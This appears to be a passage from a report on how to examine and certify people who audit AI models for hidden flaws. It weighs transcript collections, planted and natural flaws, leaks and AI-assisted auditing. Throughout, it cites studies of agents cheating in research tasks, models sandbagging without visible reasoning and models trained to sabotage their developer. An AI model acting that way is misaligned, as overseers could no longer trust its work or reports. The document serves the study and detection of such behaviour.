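The examining body would have to pay for training the models, for the computing power that candidates use and for checking that each flaw works. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every model through 50 scenarios to confirm that it showed the intended behaviour.

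Few employers would release a specialist for 12 weeks, and independent researchers would have to give up a quarter of a year's income. An affordable examination could include at most one or two models, far too few to estimate a detection rate. The examiner would have to get most of the evidence from shorter tasks.

### Shorter tasks from recorded transcripts

Transcripts are quicker to examine because the model runs are already finished. METR's MALT collection has 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and confirmed that 1,014 were clean, so an examiner could draw both flawed and clean transcripts from the collection.

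A full-length transcript can be too long for an examination. Li, Jin and colleagues (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026) collected 169 transcripts in which an AI agent cheated during machine-learning research. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating. Reading it from start to finish at 250 words a minute would take about 12 hours, and reading 20 of that length would take 30 working days. A person who skimmed could easily miss the one cheating command.

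*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, which has 517 transcripts, 249 of them clean. Its material is shorter, averaging about 26 messages per transcript. A candidate who spent 15 minutes on each transcript could review 40 in ten hours. If 20 of those contained cheating and candidates had to catch at least 14, almost everyone who detects 90% of cheating would meet the detection requirement, compared with about 6% of those who detect half. On detection, this separates strong and weak candidates at least as well as the 60-day examination, although it covers a much narrower skill.

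A candidate working from transcripts can't ask the model a follow-up question, change the instructions or rerun the test, so transcripts can't measure skill at getting full performance from a model. Some behaviour also leaves no trace in transcripts, and METR thinks that some sandbagging can't be detected from them.

Short transcripts may also make candidates look better than they are. Li and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that automated monitors get inflated scores on short transcripts with a narrow range of cheating, and the same may well be true of people. As a compromise, the exam could use many short transcripts, a few long ones with search tools, and one live model. The examiner would mark the work on the live model for method, much as CREST marks its written scenario, because one model is too small a sample to give a good estimate of a candidate's detection rate.

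### Planted and natural flaws

Someone who is good at finding planted flaws may not be good at finding natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for models trained by the method that was easiest to detect and 22.2% for those trained by the hardest. A candidate's result could therefore depend more on how the examiner planted the flaws than on the candidate's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many ways, and an examination for people should also use a variety of such models.

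It is unclear whether planted flaws are harder or easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model to show one narrow behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to audit. Taylor and colleagues think their models could be harder to catch in one respect, because they had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that developed the behaviour by itself might reveal its plan in its reasoning. METR warns that its deliberately produced examples are often obvious.

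Natural examples are more realistic but scarce. METR found 103 cases of models cheating without being prompted to. Li and colleagues found that agents rarely cheated when told not to, and that those that did used only a few methods. They collected 41 transcripts in which agents cheated naturally, and edited another 128 to include cheating.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) offers a way around this by planting an optional shortcut in a task and leaving the model to decide whether to take it. Any cheating is then the model's own, and the examiner knows where to look for it. But someone still has to decide whether each model took the shortcut.

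Clean specimens may be a bigger problem than flawed ones. The PANI researchers could cut their test pieces open to check them, but nobody can do this with an AI model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have inherited other problems from the original model. If a candidate found one of these, the examiner would wrongly count it as a false call. A fair examination would need to let candidates appeal by showing that the behaviour is real and that the examiner can reproduce it.

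### Leaks, new models and disputed answers

Tasks could leak, as they did in penetration testing, and AI models can also memorise the answers. When OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. A candidate using an AI assistant could therefore get a right answer that the assistant had memorised.

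Much of the existing material is public. Sheshadri and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Li and colleagues have released theirs, and *RH-Detect* (2026) combines MALT, TRACE and several other collections into one benchmark. Candidates could practise on this material, but an examining body would need to make its own and keep it private. METR left 3,740 of its transcripts out of the public version, partly to have a set that nobody had seen.

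OpenAI recommends privately written test items for similar reasons and admits that they take a lot of resources. Producing the answer key often takes the most. In *OSReward* (2026), three people labelled each recording of an AI agent using a computer, and reviewers settled the disagreements. The labelling, the review and a further check of the hard cases took about 800 hours in total.

New models could also make an examination obsolete. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, so a candidate who called it the best available coding test would have been right until the second audit came out. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. All the main models in *AuditBench* and both sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game are based on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. Techniques that work on it may not work on newer models.

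The five tasks would probably become outdated at different rates. Checking for an open network connection and reporting a range of results are unlikely to change much in five years, but techniques for getting a model's full performance could change within a year. A certifying body could retest those techniques every year and the other skills less often.

Some questions have no agreed answer. For *hacktrace* (2026), an independent annotator who had not seen an AI judge's labels reviewed 305 records of AI models writing code. The annotator agreed with the final labels 97.0% of the time on whether the model had taken a shortcut, but only 78.5% on the exact category. An examiner could fairly mark candidates on whether they can tell if a model took a shortcut, but should give few marks for naming the type.

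Removing every disputed item would make the examination more reliable but less like the job. Three engineers who reviewed the transcripts for TRACE rejected about 19% of them, and did so more often where the type of cheating was subjective. An evaluator's judgement may matter most in these cases. An examination could keep some of them and mark candidates on whether they explain, as METR did with its three figures, how the conclusion depends on the choice. At least two people should mark each answer separately, because examiners will disagree too.

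NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators develop and standardise ways to find and prevent cheating in tests of AI agents. Agreed definitions of cheating would also make an examination easier to mark.

### The evaluator alone or with AI tools

Following the nuclear industry's example would mean certifying people together with their AI tools and the procedure they use. An examination without tools would leave out part of the job, since few people can search a million characters for one command unaided.

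A person and an AI agent can audit models well together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual auditing procedure on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of the two clean ones. The saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, so this was an easier test than Taylor and colleagues' game. The result also does not show how well the person or the agent would have done alone. An earlier agent from Anthropic found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

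A good tool can still make its user less effective. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI agent summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% because the agent spent less time exploring and more time following up ideas from the summaries. With another tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the model confessed to faults it did not have. These tests used an AI agent, but a person could easily be misled in the same way.

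OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests what a person might miss by relying on AI. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, while software engineers identified 249. The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The audit had no planted faults to check these judgments against, so the engineers may have been too strict.

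A certificate that covers a person using a particular tool would soon be out of date. On Li and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 found an average of 55% of the cheating commands, while the newer Claude Opus 5 found 73%. A certifying body could test each new version of a tool on private transcripts, much as the nuclear industry rechecks revised software, and call evaluators back for retesting only if the results changed substantially.

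Candidates who bring their own tools would also be hard to compare, because a weak evaluator with an excellent tool could beat a strong one with a poor tool. To avoid this, the examiner could give everyone the same AI-written list of suspected cases of cheating, with some false findings added and some real ones left out. The score would then measure how well candidates catch mistakes in the list.

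The most practical certificate may have two parts. In the first, candidates would work without AI on short transcripts and test items. In the second, they would use their employer's tools and procedure to work on longer transcripts and a live model. Someone who moved to a company with different tools would repeat only the second part.
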